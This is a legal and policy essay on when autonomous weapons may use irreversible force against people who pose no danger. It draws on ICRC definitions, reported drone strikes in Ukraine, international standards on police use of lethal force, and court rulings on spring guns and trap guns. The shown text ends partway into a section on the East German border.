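# When autonomous systems may take irreversible actions against people who pose no immediate danger

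## What do "autonomous", "irreversible" and "non-threatening" mean here?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. Land mines and the radar-guided guns that warships carry against incoming missiles fit this definition, so these weapons are much older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). The range of things they can recognise has changed, as have the places where armed forces send them. Governments have argued about them for more than a decade, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Part of that argument concerns people who endanger nobody when the weapon fires, such as a wounded or sleeping soldier, a farmer crossing a field, or a man climbing a fence. This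 section defines the terms needed to discuss whether a machine may ever kill or maim such a person without someone approving that particular act.

### How an autonomous weapon works

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the fullest account of how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or a radio signal. Software or a simple mechanism compares the reading with a target profile, a general description of what the weapon is to strike, such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The weapon applies force when the two match, and "selecting" a target means only that this match has occurred.

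In an anti-personnel mine, the whole sequence can be mechanical. A soldier activates the mine by burying and arming it. The sensor is a pressure plate, the profile is any weight above a threshold, and the force is the explosion. A soldier, a child or a cow can set it off. A ship's close-in gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, goes through the same steps with better instruments. The crew switches on the automatic mode, radar tracks approaching objects, and the gun fires at those whose speed and direction match an incoming missile's. Crews can watch it work, but *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on these weapons, notes that humans are far less able than the machine to monitor and react.

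In both cases the person who activates the weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly whom or what it will strike, or when and where. Much of the ICRC's legal argument starts from this fact. If nobody picks the particular target, the user has to judge beforehand every strike the weapon could make throughout the area and time in which it is active. Authorisation of this kind is advance approval, which someone gives at activation, before anyone knows who will set the weapon off. Approval at the moment instead authorises one identified use of force immediately before it happens.

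Much military software falls outside the definition. A drone that only navigates by itself is not an autonomous weapon, nor is a program that analyses images and recommends targets to an officer. What soldiers call last-mile autonomy is also excluded. The Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both sides in Ukraine now use it routinely. An operator finds and designates a target, and software holds the lock for the final seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link, so a person has still chosen the specific vehicle or trench. Drone swarms are harder to classify. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a Wall Street Journal report on Ukrainian drones that decide among themselves which will strike, and when, once an operator has marked the area to attack. A person has still chosen the target if the operator marked a single position,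 but not if the operator marked a stretch of ground for the drones to search for targets.

The US Department of Defense uses almost the same definition as the ICRC. Some people find it too wide. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view but object that it groups together land mines, missile interceptors and AI-guided drones, which raise quite different problems. They still keep it as a base to which one can add detail. Narrower definitions also have a drawback. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then declare that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons. The wide definition is better for examining harm to people who pose no danger, because even a mine with no intelligence can kill a child.

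### Who approves, who watches

Military writers classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding a target and firing at it. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after someone approves that use of force. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while an operator supervises and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the particular strike or can prevent it.

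Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that these working labels are not agreed legal classes, and that the real degree of control depends on the weapon's design, its deployment and whether an operator can step in before it fires. For example, a sentry gun's commander can switch it off, which suggests supervision, but *Warfare* counts the gun as out of the loop because, once on, it selects targets and shoots without anyone's help. The US definition of autonomous weapons avoids this disagreement by expressly including weapons that an operator supervises and can override. On that reading, which the ICRC shares, a weapon falls outside the autonomous class only if a person approves the attack at the time.

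Supervision may still matter a great deal in practice, but how much depends on how long the operator has to intervene. An operator who has a minute to look at a screen and call off a strike has some control over it, but two seconds leaves little chance to intervene.

### What makes an action irreversible

An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its harm. Killing is the clearest example, but permanent injury also counts, as does destroying something irreplaceable, such as the only copies of a town's records. Locking a gate, sounding an alarm or stopping a car may also hurt people, sometimes badly, but someone can reopen the gate and pay compensation for the lost hour. The difference matters because people often discover a machine's error only after it has acted. If a sensor mistakes a crutch for a rifle, the operator of a barrier can apologise to the man and let him through.

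Diplomats speak of "lethal" autonomous weapons rather than irreversible actions. In September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a characterisation that refers to systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life" (quoted in Lundgren and Wood). An earlier draft by the same group, the *Rolling text* (2025), stated that a weapon stays in the class even if users can also employ it only to injure people or damage objects. Lundgren and Wood object that "capable of" is too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town and kill someone. Lethality in this sense is a property of the weapon, whereas irreversibility depends on what the weapon does on a given occasion, since a system with a gun and a loudspeaker may shoot someone or only warn them.

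### Threat and status

A non-threatening person is someone who poses no imminent threat to anyone's life or body when force would be used. An imminent threat is a danger of death or serious injury so close that waiting would mean failing to prevent it, though lawyers disagree about how close the danger must be. The person's past actions and uniform do not count, so a sniper asleep in his barracks is non-threatening. This definition separates the question of danger from the question of legal status, which two bodies of law treat very differently, and it does not settle whether the sniper's enemies may kill him.

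Law-enforcement rules are the part of human-rights law that governs force by police, border guards and other agents of the state. They require an officer to justify each use of force by the threat that the particular person poses. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), officers may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and must use it proportionately, take precautions and be accountable for it. Separate treaties and case law address how grave and imminent the danger must be before police may kill. Applying law-enforcement rules requires assessing the individual, and the ICRC thinks autonomous weapons built to target people would probably be incompatible with them.

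The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, govern attacks in armed conflict and depend largely on status. Those who plan an attack must distinguish fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may target only fighters and military objectives. They may attack an enemy fighter for belonging to the opposing forces, whatever he is doing at the time, which is called status-based targeting. Conduct can also matter, since civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers who surrender may not be attacked. "Proportionality" has a different meaning in this body of law. Commanders weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, but do not count the life of the enemy soldier they are targeting.

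Law-enforcement rules still apply in some wartime situations. Soldiers who control crowds, guard stores or run checkpoints may be doing police work. A weapon on a perimeter fence in occupied territory could fall under law-enforcement rules or the laws of war, depending on who approaches it and why.

### Four groups of people who threaten no one

Civilians are the largest group. In war, nobody may target them except while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base keeps his protection if he means to sell them for profit, but temporarily becomes a lawful target if he means to help the enemy. His status therefore depends on his intention, which no sensor measures. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt is presumed to be a civilian.

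Another group is fighters who are *hors de combat* (French for "out of the fight") because they have surrendered, been captured, or been left defenceless by wounds or sickness. Attacking them is forbidden, and a soldier can become *hors de combat* within seconds.

Enemy fighters who are asleep, retreating or not holding a weapon may be as harmless at that moment as a wounded man, but the laws of war generally treat them as lawful targets because sleep and retreat are not surrender. Of the non-threatening people considered here, they are the only ones an attacker may ordinarily kill, so any argument based on danger alone conflicts with the law in their case.

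Non-threatening people can include suspects, trespassers and people in flight, whether or not there is a war, such as a burglar running from a warehouse or a migrant crossing a border fence at night. They may have broken the law, and the state may be entitled to stop and arrest them, but law-enforcement rules tie the use of force against them to the danger they present.

The groups are fairly clear by definition, but a heat sensor that detects a person lying still in a ditch could be detecting a member of any of them. What the law permits depends on the group, so the designer of a target profile for people would have to find a measurable signal that distinguishes them.

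### What armed forces use autonomous weapons for today

The ICRC says such weapons typically attack missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. Lawyers call these military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves. A bus that carries troops is a military objective only through its use, and only while that use lasts. The ICRC adds that most autonomous weapons operate where there are no civilians or behind barriers that keep civilians out, that many are fixed in place, and that almost all have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. Armies have laid them with far fewer limits, and the harm to civilians led many states to ban anti-personnel mines.

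That description dates from October 2025. By June 2026 the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) was warning that autonomous weapons were spreading fast, and two reports from Ukraine have since suggested that practice is moving away from the older pattern. (States have not agreed on binding rules in response: a conference in November 2026 extended the Geneva talks by two years, as Anews reported.)

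The first report concerns a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made it public and described drones set to destroy anything in a given area. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without a human taking part in the final decision. The only source for the claim is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who develops drones and so has an interest in their reputation. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

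More is known about the other case. On 6 July 2026 about six Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, the Hindustan Times reported. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, explains why Ukrainian specialists believe that no human chose the final target. The drones carried cameras but no antennas to contact an operator, and they sent no radio signals. Investigators found small commercial computers inside, and said that the unencrypted memory of one held terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. Operators had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to find a target there by itself, probably the propane tanks.

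If that is right, the strike differed from the ICRC's description in every respect: propane tanks are not military by nature, people lived next to them, the weapon was mobile, and nobody could call it off. The evidence is strongest for the missing radio link, since reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two similar drones. What the software selected is less certain, because that evidence comes from specialists on one side of the war who read the code, and the newspaper's article does not include the wreck of the drone that killed the three.

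A day after the investigation appeared, Euronews (2026) wrote that there had been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons. That can only be true if "fully autonomous" excludes mines and ships' guns, and if the standard of confirmation is strict. The same week, the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross said the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting humans autonomously. Experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026) said the line had already been crossed, and cited the incidents at Zaporizhzhia and Chasiv Yar. The two incidents do not support that claim equally well. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have aimed at gas tanks and killed people by missing. The drones at Chasiv Yar hunted soldiers, if the story is true, but it has a single source. A former defence minister told The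 New York Times that Ukraine is also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. By late August 2026, nobody had reported deaths from attacks by these systems.

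## What danger must a person pose before police may kill them?

International human-rights law lets police kill someone intentionally only when strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. The rule comes mainly from Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that most states have joined. Article 6 forbids states to deprive anyone of life "arbitrarily". The treaty does not list which killings are non-arbitrary, but the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors it, has issued guidance. The most recent, *General comment No. 36* (2018), gives self-defence as an example of a non-arbitrary killing.

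The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which a UN congress on crime adopted in Havana, go into more detail. They are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard many of their key norms as binding, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*. They apply to anyone who exercises police powers, including soldiers.

### The elements of the test

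Heyns (2014), then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, divided the test for when police may kill into separate requirements in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. According to Heyns, a killing that fails any one requirement is arbitrary, and the state must show that it met them all.

The force must have a legal basis, meaning a published law that authorises it and meets international standards. A killing can therefore comply with a country's own law and still be arbitrary. Heyns looked at the legislation of 146 countries and found many laws that permit force because of the suspected offence, regardless of the danger the person poses. Some let police shoot people suspected of a crime that carries ten years in prison or more, though he thought the length of a sentence was a poor guide to whether someone is dangerous. One allows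 lethal weapons against demonstrators who try to pass a police barrier.

The force must also have a legitimate aim. For lethal force, the only legitimate aim is to save a life or protect someone from serious injury. Police may not use it just to make an arrest, clear a street or protect a shop, even if they have good reasons to do those things.

Necessity has three parts. First, lethal force must be unavoidable, so officers may not shoot a man with a knife if they can shut a door between him and everyone else. Second, officers may use no more force than the aim requires. Third, the person must pose an immediate threat when officers use that force.

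Proportionality limits even necessary force. Heyns compares necessity to a ladder of increasing force, and proportionality to a scale that determines how far up an officer may go. Shooting a thief may be the only way to stop him from escaping, and so necessary for the arrest, but his life outweighs the arrest and the officer has to let him go.

Principle 10 of the Basic Principles normally requires officers to identify themselves and warn that they will shoot, leaving enough time for the person to obey. They need not do so if a warning would put them at undue risk, endanger others or plainly serve no purpose. A warning gives the person a chance to stop being dangerous, but ignoring it does not make a harmless person dangerous.

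The last element is precaution, which Heyns thinks people often overlook. By the time an officer is deciding whether to fire, it may be too late to avoid a death that better planning would have prevented. Under the Basic Principles, governments should issue a range of weapons, along with shields, helmets and bullet-proof vests, because a protected officer has less need to fire.

Because most of these requirements concern a particular person at a particular moment, *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm 2017), a study of autonomous weapons, concluded that a human must be personally engaged in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities.

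### Firing a gun and intending to kill

Principle 9 contains two rules that people often confuse. The rule on firearms allows officers to fire at a person in self-defence, or in defence of others, against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may also fire to prevent a particularly serious crime that involves a grave threat to life, or to arrest someone who presents such a danger and resists, or to prevent that person's escape. In every case, officers may fire only if less extreme means are insufficient.

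The rule on intentional killing is stricter, allowing an officer to set out to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Suppose a gunman who has just shot several people runs towards a crowded station. The firearms rule may allow an officer to shoot him to stop him, knowing that he could die. If he falls and drops the gun, officers may not fire again to kill him. Shooting to kill is lawful in rarer situations, such as when a man has his thumb on a detonator and would be able to press it unless he were killed.

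Heyns would treat every shot at a person as potentially lethal, wherever the officer aimed. He also argued that using bombs and drone missiles is intentional lethal force, since they are designed to kill and likely to do so. On that view, police who sent an explosive drone against someone could not rely on the more permissive firearms rule by saying they only meant to stop him.

### Honest mistakes and bad planning

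An officer may be wrong about the danger. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, believing they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car they had parked there.

In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the European Convention on Human Rights, did not hold the soldiers' shots unlawful in themselves, because the soldiers had honestly believed in the threat and had good reasons to do so. But it held, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life through the way it organised and controlled the operation. The authorities let the suspects cross the border when they could have stopped them, and then presented uncertain intelligence to the soldiers as fact.

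So a shooter who wrongly believes a person is dangerous can sometimes kill them without acting unlawfully. The state is still responsible if its carelessness caused that belief. *McCann* is also a reason to examine what commanders told the shooter, how sure they were, and what earlier chances they had to avoid a confrontation.

### Shootings on the Cyprus ceasefire line

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kakoulli v. Turkey* (2005) comes closest to the situation of a weapon guarding a boundary. On 13 October 1996 Petros Kakoulli, a retired fireman, went out to collect snails and crossed the ceasefire line into northern Cyprus, where a Turkish soldier on guard duty shot him dead. The Turkish government said he had ignored shouts, gestures and two warning shots, one in the air and one at the ground, and had kept running for the boundary. His daughter's fiancé, watching from more than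 400 metres away, said Kakoulli had stopped, put down his bucket and raised his hands.

The Court held that even if Kakoulli had failed to stop promptly, that did not justify the force that killed him, so it did not need to decide whether he had obeyed. The soldier's own statement badly damaged the government's case. He told investigators that Kakoulli was about 30 metres away, walking towards the fence, and that he fired because he would not otherwise have caught him. The judges found no imminent risk of death or serious harm to anyone.

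Turkey had two better arguments. The first was that the area was dangerous, since gunmen had fired on two sentries nearby five weeks earlier and killed one of them. The Court accepted this but said that unrest alone does not entitle soldiers to open fire on people they find suspicious. Turkey also said that a garrotte and a bayonet were found in Kakoulli's boots at the post-mortem. His family said that the army had planted them. The Court did not settle the dispute, because the soldiers had seen a middle-aged man in civilian clothes with no visible weapon, and hidden weapons could not have given them a reason to shoot.

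The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted Article 2 of the European Convention more strictly than its wording suggests. The article lists making a lawful arrest among the purposes for which "absolutely necessary" force may cause death. But the Court held that there can in principle be no such necessity when officers know that the person threatens nobody's life or limb and do not suspect him of a violent offence, even if he escapes as a result. In support, it cited its earlier condemnation of shootings at the inner German border, where East Germany had also installed devices that fired automatically.

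The final shot was even harder to justify, because by then the soldiers could have arrested Kakoulli. Witnesses heard it several minutes after the first two, and a pathologist concluded that he was lying down or crouching when it killed him.

Under the guard post's standing orders, sentries were to fire at enemy personnel who entered the buffer zone and kept approaching after a warning. Such an order resembles a target profile because it depends on where a person is and how he moves. The Court doubted that the shooting complied even with these orders. The local investigators never checked whether it had, and closed the file on the ground that the soldier had done his duty. The Court found a separate violation in the investigation, partly for this reason.

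Kakoulli was one of several people shot along the line that year. In June, a Turkish-Cypriot soldier killed an unarmed Greek-Cypriot guardsman inside the buffer zone, according to a UN account quoted in a judgment on the case-law database Lexploria. In August, a demonstrator named Solomos Solomou crossed the line and started to climb a flagpole. His family said five shots hit him when he was about three metres up, according to the case text on the legal website lagen.nu. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2008 that his killing had violated the right to life. In *Andreou v. Turkey*, it reached a similar conclusion about the force used on a woman who had been watching the same protest. The judges noted that she was unarmed, had not been violent and was standing outside the buffer zone when a bullet hit her in the abdomen.

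Together, the rulings firmly establish that entering a forbidden zone is not a threat to life. They give less guidance on how much evidence of danger a guard needs before shooting, because neither Kakoulli, Solomou nor Andreou had done anything that a careful observer would have taken for an attack.

### The suspect who runs

American courts reached a similar result in a different way. On the night of 3 October 1974, a Memphis police officer, Elton Hymon, chased a suspected burglar to a fence about six feet high. With his flashlight, Hymon could see the suspect's face and hands, and he was "reasonably sure" that the suspect had no weapon. He told the suspect to halt, and when the suspect began to climb the fence, Hymon shot him in the back of the head. The suspect, Edward Garner, was 15 and had taken a purse and ten dollars. A Tennessee statute allowed police to use "all the necessary means"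 to arrest someone who fled.

In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Tennessee statute as it applied to unarmed suspects who were not dangerous. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable seizures, and the Court reasoned that shooting someone to stop him is a seizure. It then weighed the suspect's interest in his life against the state's interest in catching him, noting that a dead suspect never gets a trial. "It is not better that all felony suspects die than that they escape," the opinion says. Tennessee and the city of Memphis argued that the threat of being shot encourages suspects to surrender, which reduces violence overall. The majority found that the available evidence did not support this, and pointed out that most American police departments had already forbidden officers to shoot non-violent suspects.

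The old common-law rule allowed any force needed to catch a fleeing felon, on the reasoning that the felon would be executed anyway. It came from a time when most felonies carried the death penalty and weapons were crude.

*Garner* is less restrictive than the international standard. It allows an American officer to shoot a fleeing suspect if nothing less will stop him and there are solid grounds, which American law calls probable cause, for thinking him a significant danger to someone's life or likely to injure someone badly. The threat need not be imminent. The Human Rights Committee requires a serious and imminent threat, even if the suspect will otherwise escape from custody.

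### The reasonable officer

Since 1989 American courts have judged all police force during arrests and stops by whether it was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer on the scene. They consider how serious the crime was, what threat the person posed and whether he was resisting or fleeing. This test differs from "absolutely necessary" because a court can find that an officer who shot a man acted reasonably, even if another officer could also have reasonably talked him down.

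A recent case raised the question of how much of an encounter judges should consider. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid road tolls. When Barnes started to drive off, Felix jumped onto the car's doorsill. Two seconds later he fired the first of two shots, killing Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to the moving car and could reasonably fear for his life.

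The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Judges must consider everything relevant that led up to a shooting, because earlier events may make an ambiguous movement look threatening or harmless. But the Court expressly declined to decide whether an officer's own role in creating the danger counts against him. In this case, the officer had jumped onto the car. Under *McCann*, a European court would have had to examine that choice as part of the planning and control of the operation.

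When the case went back to the Fifth Circuit appeals court, the judges took the wider view and again found the shooting reasonable. *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), decided in September, relied heavily on the danger that a fleeing driver could pose on a busy toll road. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, objected that the ruling would let police kill anyone who drives away from a traffic stop, however trivial the offence. That overstates the ruling, since Felix was on the car when he fired, but the judges did treat flight itself as strong evidence of danger. Other judges on the same court have been less ready to clear an officer without a trial. In December 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit (2025) revived a claim against a Texas policeman who had killed a man running from officers.

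### How close is "imminent"?

Heyns defines an imminent threat strictly by time, as one that will materialise within "a matter of seconds, not hours".

Governments that carry out drone strikes have favoured a looser reading of imminence. In 2012 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, said that imminence depended partly on the window of opportunity to act and on the harm to civilians if that window were missed. His British counterpart, Jeremy Wright, argued similarly in 2017, and added that a government need not know exactly where an attack will happen or what form it will take. On this reading, a threat is imminent when now may be the last chance to prevent it, even if the attack is weeks away.

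Both men were speaking mainly about a state's right to defend itself against armed attack, which falls under different law from policing. The dispute matters here because some strikes took place far from any battlefield. Heyns cited an estimate that drones had killed at least 2,835 people in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia up to February 2014. He wrote that some of the strikes may have complied with the laws of war. Those outside armed conflict had to meet the human-rights standard, and he thought they almost certainly had not.

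There is a serious argument for the looser reading. Suppose police know that a man has built a bomb and means to use it in a crowd, and he is about to cross into territory where nobody can follow or arrest him. If they wait until he is seconds from detonating it, they will not be there to stop him. Waiting normally makes sense because something else might prevent the attack, such as an arrest or a change of mind. When nothing else will prevent it, the argument goes, waiting achieves nothing and the victims die.

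The wording of Principle 9 gives this view some support. "Imminent" appears in the clause on self-defence and defence of others, but not in the clause on preventing a grave crime or in the sentence on intentional killing. Heyns leaves out the clauses on grave crimes, arrest and escape when he quotes the principle. American case law also gives the view limited support. In an earlier case that *Barnes* discusses, police chased a driver for more than five minutes, at times at over 100 miles an hour, and shot him after his car had almost stopped. The Supreme Court upheld the shooting because he was still trying to get away and would have endangered others again.

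Defenders of the strict reading can reply that the closeness of an attack is also evidence that it will happen. A man who points a gun at a hostage has shown what he is about to do, but a man driving through a desert has shown very little, and whoever kills him is relying on informers, intercepted calls and a prediction of what he will do over days or weeks. Informers lie, and plots collapse without anyone's help. The claim that there will be no other chance to stop him is also a prediction, usually made in secret by the people who want to strike, and a court can seldom check it afterwards. Requiring an attack to be imminent does not set how probable it must be, but a longer wait leaves more ways for the prediction to be wrong, and a person killed because of a wrong prediction cannot be brought back.

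For policing, the strict reading is stronger. The Human Rights Committee closed most of the gap in the text in 2018 by adding the word "imminent" to the rule on intentional killing. The bomber example is also hard only because the police are certain of his plan and know they have no alternative, and real officers rarely know either. The car chase is much closer to the cases the strict reading allows than to a strike on someone who might attack next month, because the driver had endangered people minutes before and his wheels were still spinning.

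In practice, "the last chance to save a life" may also come to mean "the last chance to catch him". Hymon fired because Garner was about to get over the fence, and the soldier in Cyprus fired because Kakoulli was about to get away. Each may well have been right that he would have no other opportunity. But neither had any evidence that the person he shot was going to hurt anyone, and even the looser reading does not permit shooting without such evidence.

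## What have courts said about devices that shoot on their own?

Courts have been deciding cases about automatic shooting since the early nineteenth century, when the usual device was a spring gun, a loaded firearm with a wire tied to its trigger. The gun fired when anyone walked into the wire or opened a door connected to it. The soldier in Cyprus and the police officer in Memphis could see the people they shot, but a landowner who set a spring gun approved the shot in advance and found out afterwards whom he had hit, much like someone who activates an autonomous weapon.

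### Notices in an English wood

Poverty and hunger followed the Napoleonic Wars in England, and many people trespassed to find food. Landowners set spring guns and steel mantraps against them, as England's Court of Appeal recalled in *R v Cockburn* (2008). In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man entered a wood knowing that the owner had set spring guns there, accidentally trod on a wire, and was injured by the gun it set off.

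The Court of King's Bench rejected the trespasser's claim for damages. According to Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, the judges accepted that the owner could not lawfully have shot him in person, even after announcing that he would shoot anyone who came in. But they reasoned that this trespasser had taken the risk because he knew about the guns. One judge, Holroyd, added that when a trespasser knows about a gun, firing it is his own act, not that of the man who set it.

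A similar thought appears in modern writing about autonomous weapons, but as a complaint, whereas Holroyd thought it excused the owner. Brehm begins her study with the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's remark that when a lethal decision is purely automatic, the only human directly identifiable as the cause of death is the victim.

Bohlen and Burns found the reasoning in *Ilott* unconvincing. A man who walks through a wood with guns in it hopes to miss the wires, just as a man who defies an armed owner hopes that the owner will relent, and neither has agreed to be shot. They accepted that a notice posted in advance may replace the warning an owner must normally give just before he uses force, but only if he was already entitled to use that force. An owner is not entitled to kill someone for walking through his wood.

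The ruling caused such protest that Parliament overrode it seven years later. The Spring Guns Act of 1827 made it a crime to set a spring gun or mantrap with intent to kill or seriously injure, and section 31 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861 now contains the rule. The section makes no exception for landowners who put up notices, but it exempts devices set inside a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise to protect it. It also applies to anyone, such as a new owner, who knowingly leaves in place a gun that somebody else set.

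*Cockburn* was a rare prosecution under section 31. Nigel Cockburn had hung a heavy steel object with about twenty four-inch nails from the roof of his shed, so that it swung down at anyone who opened the door. In July 2006 an army officer lawfully searching the property opened it. He had put an arm across his face, and a nail went into his forearm. The jury acquitted Cockburn of wounding with intent to cause serious harm but convicted him of setting the trap. The Court of Appeal explained that, for the trap offence, it was enough that he had recognised the risk of death or serious injury, even if he had no particular victim in mind.

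English judges returned to the question of notice in *Bird v Holbrook*, an 1828 case about a shooting before the Act. The defendant grew expensive tulips in a walled garden and had lost at least £20 worth of flowers and roots to thieves. He set a spring gun without putting up a warning, and it injured a young man who had gone in to fetch a stray peafowl. The court allowed the young man to recover damages, but the judges gave different reasons. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in *Ilott*, relied mainly on the lack of notice, because a gun nobody knows about can injure people but cannot deter them. Justice Burrough said that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". A warning sign would have protected the defendant from liability under Best's reasoning but not under Burrough's, which later courts have mostly followed.

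### A shotgun in an empty farmhouse

The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned a farmhouse that nobody had lived in for years. Intruders had broken windows and stolen household goods for a decade, although the Brineys had boarded up the house and posted "no trespass" signs, the nearest 35 feet away. In June 1967 the couple tied a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward Briney first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun.

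About five weeks later, Marvin Katko, a petrol-station attendant, broke in to look for old bottles and fruit jars. When he began to open the bedroom door, the gun blew away much of his lower leg. He spent 40 days in hospital and was left with a permanent deformity. He had pleaded guilty to the theft and paid a $50 fine. A local jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Iowa court upheld the verdict.

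The majority relied on the principle, already widely accepted by American courts, that an owner may not use a device to inflict harm he could not lawfully inflict in person. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot a man for stealing jars, so they could not set up a gun to do it. The court also quoted the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American civil law, which rejects the argument that prevailed in *Ilott*. Under the Restatement, giving notice of a deadly device does not give an owner the right to install it if he could not lawfully have inflicted the same harm in person after asking the intruder to leave.

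Justice Larson dissented. The Brineys had testified that they only wanted to frighten intruders, and he thought the jury should have been required to decide whether they intended to hurt anyone. Larson had a fair point about the jury instructions, but Edward Briney never explained why, if he only meant to frighten people, he had loaded the gun and aimed it where a person would stand. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) now makes it a crime to set a spring gun that can seriously injure a person, wherever it is set.

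The rule that an owner may not do with a device what he could not lawfully do in person has exceptions. Bohlen and Burns pointed out that the law allows barbed wire, spiked railings and broken glass on walls, even though an owner who met a harmless trespasser could seldom lawfully cut his hands. These barriers are as indiscriminate as a spring gun, but courts tolerated them because the injuries are slight, owners have few other ways to protect large properties, and people can usually see a fence or expect one. Bohlen and Burns saw no comparable excuse for a device likely to kill or maim, so whether the law accepts an indiscriminate device depends largely on how severe the harm is.

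### The boy at the garage door

In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California decided whether the rule could excuse an owner from criminal punishment. Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage. Someone had stolen tools from his home, and in May 1970 he noticed that the garage lock was bent. He mounted a loaded .22 pistol, aimed it at the middle of the garage doors, and wired it to fire when one of them opened several inches. Two days later, while he was out, a 16-year-old named Stephen took off the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door. The bullet hit him in the face. Neither he nor the 15-year-old with him had a gun or a knife. Stephen testified that he was looking for musical equipment he could sell to pay a debt, but had not been sure that he would steal anything.

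A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon. On appeal he argued that he could lawfully have shot Stephen to stop a burglary if he had been at home, and that setting his pistol to fire in his absence was therefore lawful too. American courts had often accepted this kind of argument. They did not hold owners liable for what their devices did if the intruder turned out to be someone the owner could lawfully have killed in person, such as an armed robber.

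The California judges unanimously refused to apply that exception in criminal cases. Suppose two neighbours set identical guns, and one kills a man who has come to murder the family while the other kills a child looking for a ball. Under the exception, the first neighbour is innocent and the second is a criminal, although they did the same thing and knew equally little about who would come. The court agreed with the commentary to the Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws, that such a rule gives people no workable standard of conduct because "liability depends upon fortuitous results".

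The court then held that Ceballos would have lost even under the exception. Burglary in California covered so many acts, including walking into a shop to steal, that burglary alone could not justify killing. The burglary had to threaten death or serious injury, and this one did not, because Ceballos was away and only the two boys were on the premises. Most automatic guns that protect empty buildings would also have no occupant to defend, but one that covers a barracks where soldiers are asleep would.

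The court also denied the owner of a device a defence that people who fire in person often have. A man at home who reasonably mistakes a visitor for a killer may be excused, much as the soldiers in Gibraltar were not blamed for believing in a bomb that did not exist. A person who sets a trap gun is not protected just because the intruder's behaviour would have looked dangerous to him. The court explained that if he had been present, he might have seen what was happening and realised he had no right to shoot the intruder.

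This possibility of holding back is central to the judgment. The court listed children, firemen and police officers among the people whom trap guns endanger, and wrote that such devices are "without mercy or discretion". In a Virginia case cited by the Iowa court in *Katko*, a spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked front door of a shoe-repair shop. A shopkeeper behind the door would probably have seen the uniform and could have held fire.

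*Ceballos* binds only California courts, and neither it nor *Katko* involved soldiers or a national border. But the reasoning about absence does not depend on who owns the gun.

### Tripwires on the German border

East Germany used automatic killing devices on a far larger scale. After building the Berlin Wall in 1961, it fortified the border with anti-personnel mines and fence-mounted devices that sprayed metal fragments when someone disturbed a wire. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths at the border from mines, automatic devices and guards' bullets, while a private working group put the figure at 938.

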